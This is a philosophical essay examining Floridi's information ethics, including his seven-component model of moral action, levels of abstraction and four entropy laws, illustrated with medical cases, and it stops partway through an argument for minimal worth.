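# Whether the moral evaluation of an action depends on its full informational context

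## What the claim says and how strong it is

Information ethics is a theory developed since the late 1990s by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and a few collaborators. It describes people, things and their surroundings as informational entities, and it judges an action by its effect on them. It treats an action as an exchange of information among an agent (the one who acts), a patient (whoever or whatever the action affects) and the environment around both. The theory suggests that the moral evaluation of an action depends on its full informational context. That context consists of the facts of the situation, what the agent knows, believes and values, and the wider setting in which the action takes place. This wording of the claim is a reconstruction, not a quotation from Floridi. It can mean several things, some close to trivial and some very hard to satisfy.

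A nurse injects a man in hospital with an antibiotic. A doctor prescribed it, the man agreed to it, the vial is correctly labelled, and he gets better. The injection was right, and nobody has reason to blame the nurse.

If the man had refused the drug that morning and the nurse had read the refusal in his chart, the injection would be wrong and the nurse would be to blame for it, even though the needle, the dose and the movement of the hand are the same as before. If a colleague had heard the refusal but forgotten to write it down, the injection would still be wrong because it overrode the man's decision. But the nurse would not be to blame, because the nurse had no way of knowing about the refusal.

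In a version of the case without the refusal, the factory put a different drug under the antibiotic's label. The nurse made every check the hospital requires, but the injection badly hurt the man. Giving it was the wrong thing to do, since anyone who knew what was in the vial would have held back, but the nurse is not to blame. If she had noticed that the liquid was cloudy when it should have been clear, she would have had reason to suspect the label. She would then be to blame for going ahead, though the harm and the wrongness of the injection would be the same.

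The two verdicts can also differ in the other direction. If the cloudy vial held the right drug after all, the injection did the man good, but the nurse was still careless. *Information ethics* (Floridi, 1999) describes a similar case as a form of moral luck, in which an agent who judges only from her own interest happens to respect the patient's rights.

These verdicts on the injection are fact-relative, meaning they depend on how things actually are. Some philosophers prefer evidence-relative verdicts, which depend on what the agent's evidence supports. They would call the injection from the mislabelled vial right and the injection from the suspicious vial wrong. Both sides agree that the verdict depends on more than the needle entering the arm, but they disagree about whether it depends on the contents of the vial or the nurse's evidence about them.

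### The terms

Moral evaluation covers at least a verdict on the act (right, wrong, permitted) and a verdict on the agent (praise, blame, excuse). Floridi, in *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope*, similarly distinguishes accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable if it is the source of some good or evil, and responsible only if it also has the intentions and awareness that make praise or blame fitting. In his example, a search-and-rescue dog is accountable for saving lives but not responsible, because to the dog the search is a game. The nurse with the mislabelled vial is likewise accountable but hardly responsible. Accountability settles whose act it was, so it is not a verdict on the act. Floridi adds that an agent's responsibility tends to increase with the agent's information, which fits the case of the cloudy liquid.

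Floridi's *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere* defines an action as a process that relates one or more sources (the agent) to one or more destinations (the patient), and his full model of an action has seven parts. *ApplE* (Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar, 2025), a formal list of ethical classes and relations from which a program can draw inferences, defines an action more simply as "something that is done" and context as the circumstances in which an event occurs. That definition of context doesn't specify whether the circumstances include the nurse's beliefs. The injection cases show that they have to, at least when we judge the nurse.

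Floridi uses "information" in two ways. *Information Technologies and the Tragedy of the Good Will* defines it as data that are well formed, meaningful and true, such as "the train to London leaves at 11 am". By that definition, a false label carries no information about what is in the vial, although the fact that the vial bears that label is information. An informational context made up only of information in this strict sense would leave out the nurse's false belief about the drug, and with it her excuse, so the broader definition above includes beliefs and values as well as facts. In the second, ontological use, the man, the vial and the hospital can each count as an informational object, which is a bundle of properties and ways of behaving.

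Information ethics grew out of computer ethics, which in the 1990s worked mostly from case studies of problems such as hacking, privacy and software theft. Floridi complained that most philosophers looked down on computer ethics as a professional ethics, on a level with an ethics of carpentry. He presented his alternative at a conference in the Netherlands in March 1998 and published it the next year. (He has also written that the theory dates from the early nineties, but his footnote to that remark gives the 1998 conference.) He argued that the case studies shared a concern for whatever received the action, that is, for the information and its environment. He generalised from this concern, intending information ethics to be a "macroethics", a theory for every field, on a footing with consequentialism or Kant's ethics of duty. Its basic question was what is good for informational entities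 and for the infosphere, his name for the whole environment of such entities and their relations. Other people use the name "information ethics" more loosely, for example for the ethics of libraries or business data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computer and Information Ethics* also distinguish Floridi's theory from the broader and less rigorous one of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, whose materialism Floridi does not share.

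### Dependence, fullness and procedure

The claim about context has three readings. *V*(*a*, *c*) stands for the correct verdict on an action of kind *a* in a context *c*, where *c* is a long list of features, such as whether the man refused, what the vial holds, and what the nurse noticed.

- **Dependence.** Some contextual facts can change the verdict. For at least one kind of action *a* there are contexts *c* and *c*′ such that *V*(*a*, *c*) and *V*(*a*, *c*′) differ.
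- **Fullness.** Nobody can rule out any part of the context in advance. For every kind of action and every feature, there are two contexts that differ in that feature alone and in which the verdicts differ.
- **Procedure.** A sound judge must consult all of it, looking up every feature of *c* before giving a verdict.

Dependence is a very modest claim, and almost everybody accepts it. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, use the familiar rule that no vehicle may enter the park. If an ambulance has to reach an injured person there, it should go in. They also imagine a rescue robot, ordered to let no human injure another, that finds a bystander cutting open a victim's windpipe so that the victim can breathe. People who build software make a similar point. *A Conceptual Model for Context Awareness in Ethical Data Management* (2025) says that ethical rules can depend on the circumstances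 in which people must apply them. Some general theories also include dependence. Ridge (2001), in *Saving Scanlon*, quotes T. M. Scanlon's definition of wrongness, on which an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would disallow its performance "under the circumstances".

The claim that moral evaluation depends on context needs only one example to be true. Its obvious opponent is someone who believes in moral rules without exceptions. Aijaz and colleagues present Kant this way, as holding that killing is an offence whatever the context, and contrast him with Bentham and Mill, who would permit a killing that saves more lives than it takes. But even if the rule against killing has no exceptions, the evaluation of other actions could still depend on context. Applying the rule also requires finding out whether a given act was a killing, which for an injection depends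 on what was in the vial.

Dependence does not entail fullness. A hospital might have only one rule about injections, which is that an injection is wrong if the person refused it and permitted otherwise. Verdicts under this rule depend on context, since a refusal reverses them, but the rule excludes in advance the label, the dose, the nurse's motives and everything else. The rule is bad but coherent. A defender of fullness has to show that it is bad, and that every longer set of rules is bad too, however many are added. One can also accept dependence in general and reject fullness for a particular kind of act. Szabo and Modgil mention the absolute prohibition on torture, which stands even when the victim is a terrorist who knows the location of a ticking bomb. Someone who accepts that prohibition can still let the ambulance into the park, but she has decided before hearing any torture case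 that the number of people near the bomb will not change her verdict.

Fullness does not entail procedure, even for a judge with unlimited time. Suppose that only two features could matter, the refusal and the label, and that either a refusal or a wrong label makes the injection wrong. Each feature passes the test for fullness, because each decides the verdict in some case. But a judge who learns that the man refused does not need to read the label, because the injection is wrong even if the label is correct.

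Admittedly, condemning the injection in this example takes less checking than clearing it. A refusal is enough to condemn it, but to clear it the judge must also check the label, and if there were ten thousand possible defects, she would have to check them all. So a favourable verdict does require checking every possible defect, provided that a sound verdict has to be certain. That premise is hard to believe. A woman in anaphylactic shock needs adrenaline within minutes. There may well be some remote fact that would make the injection wrong, but a nurse who went looking for it would let her die. The nurse checks what she has time to check, and nobody would call her judgement unsound for that.

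If the moral evaluation of an action depends on its full informational context, a fixed checklist that omits any feature of that context can't guarantee the right verdict. For any omitted feature, there are by hypothesis two cases that differ only in that feature and call for different verdicts. The checklist gives the same verdict in both, so it is wrong in at least one. This is a reason to treat verdicts as open to revision, which is a much weaker requirement than a duty to consult everything.

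The underlying distinction is between a standard of correctness and a method for meeting it. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) bases its account of moral reasoning on this distinction. Its standard is an imaginary unbounded agent who represents every morally relevant entity and reasons exhaustively about how they affect one another. The full context is therefore part of the standard, though no finite agent can consult all of it. The paper scores real agents by "moral regret", the loss they can expect from judging by a simplified picture, and compares strategies that have the same amount of time and computing power.

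Floridi's own texts tend to support fullness and count against procedure. The nearest he comes to the reconstructed claim is the remark that "no aspect of reality is extraneous to IE", where IE is information ethics. That remark is about what can have a moral claim on an agent at all, and a further step is needed to reach a claim about what could reverse the verdict on a particular injection. His view of method is much less demanding. His well-meaning agent wants as much relevant information as the circumstances require, and has limited time, memory and energy to get it. He thinks that our first duty is to try to understand before acting "whenever possible". He even allows that an agent may do better with less information, for example when a fair assessment requires that the assessor not know whose work it is. I don't see how to reconcile any of this with procedure, and it seems unfair to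 attribute procedure to him.

### Varying judgements and varying standards

All three readings are normative claims about which verdicts are correct or how a judge ought to proceed. Psychologists also have evidence for the descriptive claim that people's judgements vary with context. Kanwal and colleagues cite Piaget's finding that young children put more weight on the outcome of an act and consider intention more as they mature, along with recent work in which adults under mental load shift back towards outcomes. A small child, or an adult doing mental arithmetic, would probably judge the nurse with the mislabelled vial more harshly than a rested adult would, but the judge's age or distraction does not affect whether she is guilty.

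Societies differ as well. *Morality Here and There* draws on anthropologists' reports of peoples who avoid talking about other people's states of mind. A Sherpa, asked why somebody did something, may give a one-word answer or ask how he is supposed to see into other people's heads. In such a society, people might never discuss the nurse's suspicions about the cloudy liquid. Those suspicions could still bear on her guilt, and people could still believe that they do, since people can hold opinions about motives without voicing them.

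An argument from what people say to a normative claim needs a further premise. Szabo and Modgil report a common objection to the trolley problem, in which one must choose whether to steer a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. People object that they know nothing about the six. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the less one can foresee the remoter consequences of an act, the less weight a consequentialist verdict on it may deserve. The objection alone does not establish this conclusion, which rests mainly on the premise that unreliable forecasts deserve less trust.

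Relativism is a claim about the moral standard itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* distinguishes empirical, metaethical and normative versions. The empirical version is that deep and widespread moral disagreements exist across societies. The metaethical version is the easiest to confuse with dependence on context. Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, defines it as the view that there is no single true or most justified morality. *Foundations for Moral Relativism* compares "wrong" with "tall". Who counts as tall depends on the standard for a particular population, and there is no universal standard. The relativist thinks the same is true of wrongness, so two peoples who disagree about female circumcision may both be speaking the truth.

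A simple test separates this from dependence. Hold fixed every fact about the injection, including the refusal, the label and the nurse's evidence, and ask whether the correct verdict can still differ according to whose standard one applies. A relativist says that it can. Someone who accepts dependence and a single moral standard says that it cannot, because only a difference in the facts could make a difference to the verdict. Kagan, in *Answering Moral Skepticism*, has a helpful comparison with diet. A person short of calcium should eat plenty of dairy products and a person who cannot digest lactose should avoid them, yet in each case there is a right answer about what to eat. (Kagan goes on to apply the point to relativism too, to show that relative facts can be objective in one sense.)

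The test is harder to apply when the facts include local customs. What counts as a refusal or an insult may differ from one town to the next, so a full account of the context would have to include these customs. This is still context dependence as long as one standard determines how customs count. Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, notes that some disagreements between societies may arise because people have to apply the same values under different conditions. He also gives the relativist's reply that disputes over eating animals, the status of the foetus or the sacrifice of one innocent person for a hundred others do not seem to arise this way.

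Moral contextualism, despite its name, belongs to a separate debate, which is not about the context of an act such as the nurse's. *Moral Contextualism and Moral Relativism*, a paper in the philosophy of language, concerns how the truth of a sentence containing "right" or "wrong" depends on the context of the person who utters or assesses it.

"Absolute" is ambiguous too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines absolutism, the usual opposite of relativism, as the view that at least some truths or values apply at all times and in all places. An absolutist of this kind can accept dependence and even fullness, because a standard that applies to everyone can still make any fact relevant. The ban on torture is absolute in a different sense because it allows no exceptions, and only absolutes in this sense conflict with fullness.

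## Floridi's model of a moral action

In his 2002 paper on the intrinsic value of information objects, Floridi treats a moral action as a system of seven interacting components: the agent, the patient, the action itself, the agent's frame of values and memories, the facts of the situation, the general environment, and the particular situation in which the action takes place. His terms for them come from object-oriented programming, a way of organising software. This list of what the context contains makes it easier to assess the claim that nobody can rule out any part of that context in advance.

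### Objects, data and methods

An object-oriented program consists of objects, each of which packages some data with the operations, called methods, that can act on them. Programmers used to think of a program mainly as a procedure that takes in data, works on them and puts out a result. In an object-oriented program, one object sets off another by sending it a message, and the receiving object's methods determine what happens next. A bank's software might have an object for each account, with a balance and a method for withdrawals. If the balance is £20 and the object receives a message requesting £50, the method returns an error.

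Floridi explains the idea with a chess pawn. Its data are its colour and its position on the board. Its methods are three rules: it moves forward one square at a time (or two on its first move), it captures only diagonally forward, and on the far side of the board it turns into another piece, though not a king. It also inherits features from the wider class of chess pieces. For example, an opponent can capture it, as they can any piece except the king. If the wooden pawn goes missing, the players can replace it with a cork and carry on, because the wood isn't what makes it a pawn. Floridi concludes that the real pawn is an information object.

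Floridi's three rules don't mention capture en passant, which a pawn may make only immediately after an enemy pawn advances two squares and lands beside it. A pawn's legal moves therefore depend on the recent history of the game as well as on its own colour and position. The omission is harmless in a sketch, but it shows how easy it is to miss part of a thing's context when describing the thing on its own.

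### The seven components in one disclosure

A neurologist diagnoses a city bus driver with epilepsy, and he asks her not to tell anyone. That afternoon she calls the bus company and tells its personnel manager about the diagnosis.

The neurologist is the agent, because she starts the process. As an object she has data, such as her job and what she has read in the driver's file, and methods, such as prescribing a drug or making a call. The driver is a patient in both the model's sense and the medical one. The manager is also a patient in the model's sense, because he receives the call and Floridi allows an action to have more than one patient. The driver never hears the call, but it changes his situation before the company does anything, because the manager now knows something the driver wanted to keep secret.

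The action is a series of messages. In her call to the company, the neurologist gives her own name, then the driver's, then the name of his disease, and she answers a question about how often he has seizures. Treating the call as a series is useful because its parts can deserve different verdicts. If she had said only that he must not drive for the time being, the company could have taken him off the road without learning why. The outcome also depends on the methods of whoever receives the messages. One manager would find the driver a desk job, while another would dismiss him.

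The fourth component is the shell, the agent's personal world of information. In Floridi's model, it contains moral values, prejudices, habits, phobias, beliefs from the agent's education and memories of earlier moral experiences. The shell filters the facts before the agent acts on them. Suppose that years ago the neurologist kept quiet about another driver, who then had a seizure at the wheel. That memory makes the danger to passengers vivid to her, and she may hardly take in this driver's remark that he has already asked for a transfer. Agents have only partial access to, and control over, their shells, so she could be sincerely wrong about why she made the call.

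Only the agent has a shell in the model, so the driver's wish for secrecy has to go among his data, although it matters at least as much as anything in the neurologist's memory. Floridi admits that the shell is part of the agent, and he separates the two only because that is useful.

The fifth component is factual information about the situation, such as the date of the driver's last seizure, whether he takes his tablets and whether the law obliges doctors to report him. The agent need have only part of this information. If the driver resigned that morning, that fact is included too, though the neurologist has no way of knowing it. The model groups facts she could know with facts she couldn't, even though only those she could know bear on whether she is to blame. A false belief cannot be part of this component. If she misread the scan and the man doesn't have epilepsy, her mistake fits most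 naturally in the shell, although nearly all the examples of what a shell contains are moral or emotional.

The two remaining components are the infosphere and the envelope. The infosphere is the general environment, including the culture, family, finances and working conditions of the people involved. In this example, it includes the rules of medical confidentiality, the driver's mortgage and what people in the town think of epilepsy. The envelope, a term Floridi borrows from robotics, is the region of the infosphere, in space and time, where the action happens. The envelope of the call contains the clinic and the company's office that afternoon, a colleague within earshot of the manager, and a bus that the driver is due to take out at four o'clock.

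The components overlap, because the infosphere includes every agent, patient and message and so already contains most or all of the others. The smaller components are more useful for judging the call, since examining the infosphere means looking everywhere, while examining the shell means asking about the neurologist's memories and fears.

### Propagation

The call continues to have effects after the neurologist hangs up. Floridi compares a message to a vector, which has a direction and a force, and contrasts it with a switch, which is either on or off. He uses another programming term, propagation, for the way an operation starts at one object and passes to others along the links between them. The agent loses control of a message's effects almost as soon as she sends it.

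The manager tells the depot, and somebody else takes out the four o'clock bus, so the call has changed the envelope. The driver learns who informed on him and stops reporting his seizures, which leaves his next doctor with worse factual information. Other people in the town hear the story and keep quiet about their own blackouts, which affects the infosphere at large. The neurologist learns what breaching a confidence does to her. If she suffers no consequences, she may give less weight to the next request for secrecy, which would change her shell. She has become a patient, in Floridi's sense, of her own action. Floridi recognises such cases, including suicide and the vices that people acquire by repeating acts that may not have been wrong in themselves.

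Floridi concludes that in principle one may treat all seven components as patients. This is broader than the ordinary idea that a patient is a person or an animal. Whether damage to a shell or a medical record matters in itself depends on his theory of the value of informational entities.

Floridi describes the effects of a message as "a gradually decreasing continuum", which would let a judge stop tracing them once they became small. But he gives no argument that effects usually fade, and some plainly grow. He also says that the vector can change in direction and force, and his example is an abused child who grows up to abuse others. The harm to the second child may be at least as great as the harm to the first. Floridi says that, for convenience, he considers only the patients whom an action affects directly. The model has no rule for deciding when a judge should stop tracing effects.

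### Levels of abstraction

Every description leaves something out. Floridi gives the example of Mary, who can be described as the unique individual with that name, as a woman, as a human being, as an animal, as a form of life or as a physical body. These descriptions are at different levels of abstraction. The higher the level, the fewer features it includes and the more things it covers. As an animal, Mary is grouped with dogs and herrings. As an information object, she has something in common with a customer profile in a database. Floridi adds that describing her this way does not mean that she is only an information object.

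In *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, Floridi builds an exact definition of a level of abstraction from typed variables. A typed variable is a name together with the set of values it may take. It becomes an observable when somebody states which feature of the thing under study it stands for. If Peter in Oxford and Ann in Rome each use a variable *h* for a person's height, but Peter measures in feet and Ann in metres, they have the same typed variable and two different observables. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables, written *L* = {*o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₙ}.

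A level usually needs a further rule about which combinations of values can occur. Each of the four traffic lights at a crossroads can be green, but if they work properly they are never all green at once. Floridi calls such a rule the behaviour of the system at that level.

The choice of values matters as much as the choice of observables. For a traffic light in Rome, the values {red, amber, green} are enough. In Oxford, red and amber also light up together, so the set needs a fourth value. An observable for the driver's consent could have only the values yes and no, or it could also distinguish a refusal from never having been asked, and free agreement from agreement under pressure. If only yes and no are available, someone has to record a driver who was never asked as one or the other, and that decision already favours one side of a moral argument.

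Another of his examples helps explain why verdicts can look arbitrary. Someone watching a game of chess can see which of the columns running between the two players each piece is in, but not how far along the column it is. A bishop's move looks the same as a rook's move sideways, a rook moving forward appears to stand still, and captures seem to happen at random. Someone who sees only the rows has a similar difficulty, but combining the two sets of observations recovers the whole game. A person who knew only that doctors had disclosed diagnoses, and that some disclosures were right and others wrong, would be in a similar position to either viewer. The pattern might become clear once she added an observable for consent.

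Floridi says that factual information is the one component that stays the same when the level changes. This can only be true of the component as a category, because the facts anyone can state still depend on the level's observables. If those observables don't include consent, no one can report at that level that the driver refused.

### Morality as a threshold

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, treat morality as a threshold on the observables at a given level of abstraction. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. The definition doesn't depend on free will, feelings or intentions, so a program can be evil in this sense without deserving blame. One way to write the threshold is as a function *f* of the observables' values. The agent is good as long as *f* never exceeds a tolerance *t*, which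 people have to set.

Suppose a clinic uses a program to write to employers about whether people are fit for work, and each monthly run counts as one action. In March the program sends 1,000 letters, 30 of them late. At a level whose two observables are the number of letters sent and the number of late letters, let *f* be the second divided by the first. Then *f* = 30/1,000 = 0.03, which is within a tolerance of 0.05, so the program passes.

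Now add a third observable, the number of letters that revealed a diagnosis without permission. There were 4 of these among the letters that went out on time, and the clinic decides to count each as ten late letters. The new function gives (30 + 10 × 4)/1,000 = 0.07, which is over the tolerance, so the program is evil. If the clinic counts each disclosure as only four late letters, the result is 0.046 and the program is good again. The letters are the same throughout. The verdict changed because somebody added an observable and then altered a weight. (It would change again if each letter were a separate action and the threshold allowed no disclosures, since a single one would then be enough to make the program evil.)

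Floridi and Sanders think their view is especially informative for software whose observables are numbers. It is much less helpful with the neurologist, because nobody has an agreed list of observables for her call, let alone a formula for weighing a broken confidence against the safety of forty passengers. Even for software, people have to decide what to count and how much weight to give each thing before they can calculate anything.

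### What "full" can mean

A level for the neurologist's call could have three observables: whether the driver agreed, whether she named the disease, and whether he carries passengers. If each has two values, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible contexts, and a judge could write down a verdict for each. A judge who knew the three values for a particular call would have full information at that level. With four values for consent there would be 16 contexts, which is still manageable. The demand that a sound judge consult everything becomes reasonable at this level, because there are only three observables to consult.

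But no level contains every observable, because a level has to be finite and there is no end to what one could observe about the call. One could count the people within one metre of the telephone, within two metres, and so on. Adding observables to a level, or combining two levels as in the chess example, produces another finite level with something missing. So "the full informational context" has a definite meaning only at a chosen level. When Floridi discusses how to compare episodes in the history of science, he warns that absolute questions, which leave out the level, "just create an absolute mess".

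This is a problem for fullness, the reading on which every feature of the context can change some verdict. A level of abstraction is in effect a fixed checklist, and if fullness is true, no fixed checklist can always give the right verdict. A defender of fullness therefore has to say that correct verdicts don't depend on the level, and that a judge uses a level only to approximate the facts that determine those verdicts.

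The alternative is to say that a verdict is correct only relative to a level of abstraction. That leaves a narrower claim, roughly that evaluation depends on all the observables at the chosen level. Even that may be false, because the level may include an observable that doesn't affect the evaluation, such as the colour of the telephone.

The informational level covers everything that exists, but in little detail, because it is the highest level and so has the fewest observables. At this level, the driver's diagnosis and his lunch order are both just data about him. To explain why it is worse to reveal the diagnosis, a judge has to go down to a level that includes people, diseases and jobs. Floridi accepts something close to this. He says that moral considerations at lower levels can override the respect due to an information object as such, and he denies that his theory treats human beings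 as mere numbers.

### Who chooses the level

If the verdict can change with the level, whoever chooses the level seems to choose the verdict. The bus company and the driver might describe the neurologist's call differently without either saying anything false. She did well if the call is described, as the company might, by whether the diagnosis was accurate and the passengers are safer. The driver might instead describe it by whether he had agreed to it and whether she kept his confidence, and on that description she did badly.

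The same difficulty affects the question of what counts as an agent. Under Floridi and Sanders's three guidelines, an agent responds to a stimulus by changing state, can change state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether a thing meets any of these guidelines depends on the level of abstraction at which it is described.

Donald Michie's noughts-and-crosses machine, described in 1961, illustrates this. It consisted of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it might face, and the coloured beads in each box stood for possible moves. After every game the operator removed beads for moves that had led to a loss and added beads for moves that had led to a win or a draw. A spectator who watches a long run of games sees the machine change the way it plays, so the machine is an agent at the spectator's level. It is not an agent at the level of the operator,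 who can also open the boxes and read the instructions, and so finds one rule that never changes.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* objects to Floridi and Sanders using a similar contrast, between the user's view of an artificial agent and the designer's. It considers an agent that runs on a table of instructions that cannot be modified. It argues that this agent is not a moral agent at the designer's level, and that the designer is wholly responsible for whatever it does. Floridi and Sanders can accept the claim about responsibility, because they separate responsibility from the question of whether an agent does good or evil. But they can't accept that the agent is not a moral agent at all unless they also agree that the designer's level is the right one for deciding this.

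Floridi replies to this kind of objection that people choose levels of abstraction for a purpose and can assess them by how well they serve it. For example, judging a wine requires observables such as colour, acidity and length, while ordering a case of it requires the maker, vintage, supplier and price, and the tasting notes are irrelevant. He denies that any level is acceptable as long as one declares it. Some levels make better use of the same data, cohere better with other levels, or better meet the explanatory and predictive needs for which people adopted them. He calls this position pluralism without relativism.

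The reply works well for wine, where buyers and tasters know what they want and do not compete. It works less well for the bus driver, because the company wants safe buses and he wants control over his medical history. Their dispute is partly about which purpose the description should serve, and how well it explains and predicts doesn't settle that. A level of abstraction that omits consent might predict perfectly which disclosures end in dismissal, but it would still leave out what the driver is complaining about.

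A better test for moral purposes would be to look for two cases that are alike at a proposed level but plainly deserve different verdicts. A level is bad for judging the neurologist, for example, if it can't distinguish a case where the driver asked her to make the call from one where he begged her not to. This test rules out the company's description. It also rules out the driver's, which leaves out the passengers and so can't distinguish a man who drives forty people a day from one who works alone at a desk. But the test relies on moral judgements about the pairs of cases, which the method of levels doesn't supply.

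A level's purpose also has to be stated somewhere, and it is not one of the observables. In *On Floridi's Method of Levels of Abstraction* (2014), Van Leeuwen asks whether it is clear what a level is and how to specify one, and suggests that a level may need an annotation, outside the level, to specify its perspective. That seems right for moral uses, because the company's and the driver's descriptions would be easier to argue about if each came with a note stating its purpose.

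### Resource, product and target

Floridi makes a related complaint that, since the 1980s, writers had each identified information ethics with one part of what an agent does with information. In his model, an agent uses some information as a resource, generates other information as a product, and in doing so affects an informational environment, which is the target. He draws these three relations as arrows.

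An ethics of information as a resource deals with what people need to know before they act. Its topics include informed consent, judicial evidence and the reliability of sources. An ethics of information as a product covers lying, libel, plagiarism and propaganda. Kant's discussion of lying is a classic example. An ethics of information as a target covers privacy, censorship, the burning of libraries and the spread of computer viruses.

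Putting an issue under the wrong arrow can give a wrongdoer a defence. If we treat hacking as an issue about resources, a hacker can plead that he made no use of what he found. Floridi answers that hacking is a breach of privacy because the hacker entered the system without permission, whatever he did with its contents.

The neurologist could use a similar defence. In terms of resources, she was well informed, since she had examined the driver and read the scan. Her product was a true statement. She appears at fault only when one considers the target, which includes the driver's medical privacy. A judge who looked at a single arrow would miss either the breach or her reasons for it.

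Floridi thinks any single arrow is too narrow, for two reasons. First, many issues fall under several arrows at once. Iago's lies are a product for Iago and a resource for Othello. Censorship restricts people both as readers and as writers, and deliberate misinformation involves all three arrows. Second, some issues arise only from interactions between arrows, so they don't fit naturally under any one of them. His examples are the constant monitoring of everything that concerns a person, and the ownership of information through copyright and patents, which affects users and producers and shapes the environment they share.

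Floridi's remedy is to bring the three arrows together, follow information from its creation to its possible destruction, and describe everyone and everything involved, including the agent, as part of the infosphere. The last step turns what he calls the external version of the model into the internal one. In the external version, the agent uses, makes and affects information, while in the internal version she is also an informational object, and her actions are changes within her own environment. He compares the three arrows to a ladder that one climbs and then throws away.

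The two reasons support the first two steps better than the last, which needs its own argument. They show that someone who studies only resources will misjudge hacking and someone who studies only products will have little to say about surveillance. A theorist could correct both mistakes by studying all three arrows together, without describing the neurologist or her telephone as an informational object. Floridi himself says that other approaches may share the first two steps and that the last changes what "information" means.

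### What the list supports

The seven components are useful to anyone who has to judge an action because they list places where relevant information may lie. A hospital committee investigating the neurologist's call would be doing its job badly if it never asked about her earlier experience, the driver's finances or the colleague in the manager's office. If it went through the list, it would probably ask about all three.

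It does not follow that everything in those places is relevant. Floridi means his account to cover every action, morally loaded or not. If the neurologist had rung the manager to talk about football, the call would also have had an agent, a patient, a series of messages, a shell, facts, an envelope and an infosphere around it. So being in the model does not by itself make an item morally relevant. When the neurologist rings about epilepsy, her shell includes her phobias, perhaps a fear of spiders, and the envelope includes the colour of the telephone. The colour could matter if, for instance, the company recorded every call to the red telephone. But a defender of fullness would need a separate explanation of this kind for every item.

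Floridi doesn't treat all seven components as equally important. He says that the decisive elements in assessing an action are the status of the agent and the patient and the changes the action causes in them. The manager's earshot and the driver's mortgage matter because they help determine those changes. Judging the neurologist also requires knowing which changes are good and which are bad, and none of the seven components contains that information.

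## How information ethics gets from a description to a verdict

Floridi's model of an action needs a standard for telling good changes from bad ones, which he adapts from environmental ethics. Some environmental philosophers hold that living things matter in themselves and that suffering is bad in itself. Floridi replaces life with existence, and suffering with what he calls entropy.

### Worth, entropy and the four laws

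On Floridi's theory, everything that exists has some worth of its own simply because it is an informational entity, regardless of how useful it is or how fond anyone is of it. This covers people, spiders, stones and paintings, and even ancestors and future generations. The minimum worth is the same for everything, and other considerations can override it. Above the minimum, worth comes in degrees, from a customer profile in a database, which deserves a little careful attention, to human dignity, which deserves absolute respect.

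Floridi holds that only a logical impossibility, such as a round square, has no worth, and that no object is bad in itself. He locates evil only in actions, which he treats as messages, and an action is evil when it damages its patient, the thing it acts on. A landmine would therefore have some slight worth as an object, and the evil would lie in laying it and in the explosion.

Entropy here means the destruction or corruption of informational entities, not the quantity that physicists measure. Destruction eliminates an entity, while corruption removes some of its properties. Floridi's 1999 paper had instead defined entropy as the amount of disorder or randomness in a system bearing energy or information. Siponen (2005), in *A Pragmatic Evaluation of the Theory of Information Ethics*, quotes that definition and objects that thinking and giving off heat both produce entropy. The later definition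 avoids this objection but not his example of using an eraser, because rubbing out a sentence destroys it.

The newer definition also has a difficulty, because the 2002 paper counts a marked reduction in "value" as a form of entropy. A judge therefore has to know what is valuable before she can recognise entropy. For example, sanding a plank removes its roughness and some of its wood, and whether that corrupts or improves the plank depends on which properties were worth keeping.

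Floridi's standard has four laws, which he numbers from zero:

- **Law 0.** Do not cause entropy in the infosphere.
- **Law 1.** Prevent entropy.
- **Law 2.** Remove entropy.
- **Law 3.** Promote the flourishing of informational entities, and of the whole infosphere, by preserving, cultivating and enriching their properties.

The lower the number of the law an action breaks, the worse the action is and the more its agent is to blame. An action deserves praise if it satisfies law 0 and at least one other law, and the best actions satisfy all four. An action that satisfies only law 0 usually has no moral significance.

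### A weather archive and a computer virus

A technician clearing out a closed weather station finds a disk that holds the only copy of a century of rainfall readings. Suppose nobody will ever read them and looking after them burdens no one. If he wipes the disk, he breaks law 0. If he leaves it to rot in a damp cupboard, he breaks law 1. If he copies the readings to a sound disk, he satisfies both laws, and if he also repairs the garbled entries and adds an index, he satisfies laws 2 and 3 as well. Under these laws, the four options run from worst to best. A utilitarian who counts only pleasure and pain would have no reason to prefer any of them.

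Siponen's example of a computer virus is harder. A virus is a coherent packet of information, so it has worth and a right to develop in a way appropriate to its nature, which for a virus means spreading. Suppose a technician finds one corrupting a hospital's patient records. Deleting it breaks law 0, and leaving it alone breaks law 1. Since breaking a lower-numbered law is worse, the ranking seems to favour leaving the virus alone. Siponen raises the same problem about killing cockroaches suspected of spreading SARS in Hong Kong. Capurro (2008), in *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology*, adds the example of spam, citing a forecast that it would make up over 40 billion of the roughly 97 billion emails sent each day in 2007.

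Floridi can avoid the absurd verdict. He allows that most of the actions we call good cause some entropy, and that we accept them because they leave the infosphere better on the whole. Floridi (2009), in *Understanding Information Ethics*, accepts that people must destroy a biological virus for the sake of everything else. His distinction between objects and messages also helps, because it is the virus's attack that deserves no respect. The technician could keep one sample on an isolated machine and delete every other copy, at almost no cost in entropy. (He says himself that it would be silly to treat the destruction of an old copy of a database as a crime.)

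But once a large enough gain can outweigh a breach of law 0, the numbering no longer settles conflicts between the laws. The judge then needs some way to weigh the total good against the total harm. In 1999 Floridi suggested that information theory might supply the mathematics. Siponen doubted that ordinary computer users could calculate entropy, though they have a rough idea of happiness and pain. Ten years later Floridi called such measures irrelevant and said these assessments require practical wisdom, "not a pocket calculator".

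That answers the complaint about calculation, but it doesn't help the neurologist much. Her call damages the driver's privacy and may prevent a crash. Both points are clear without information ethics, and people disagree about how much each one matters. Floridi's one guide is that an entity ranks higher the more it contributes to the welfare of the infosphere. This is circular, because nobody can measure that welfare without first knowing how much the entities in it matter. It also seems to rank a surgeon above a man with advanced dementia, which fits badly with absolute respect for human dignity.

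### The argument for minimal worth

The laws depend on the premise that everything has some worth of its own. Floridi's argument for it has three steps.

1. Some beings who are neither rational nor free deserve respect for their own sake.
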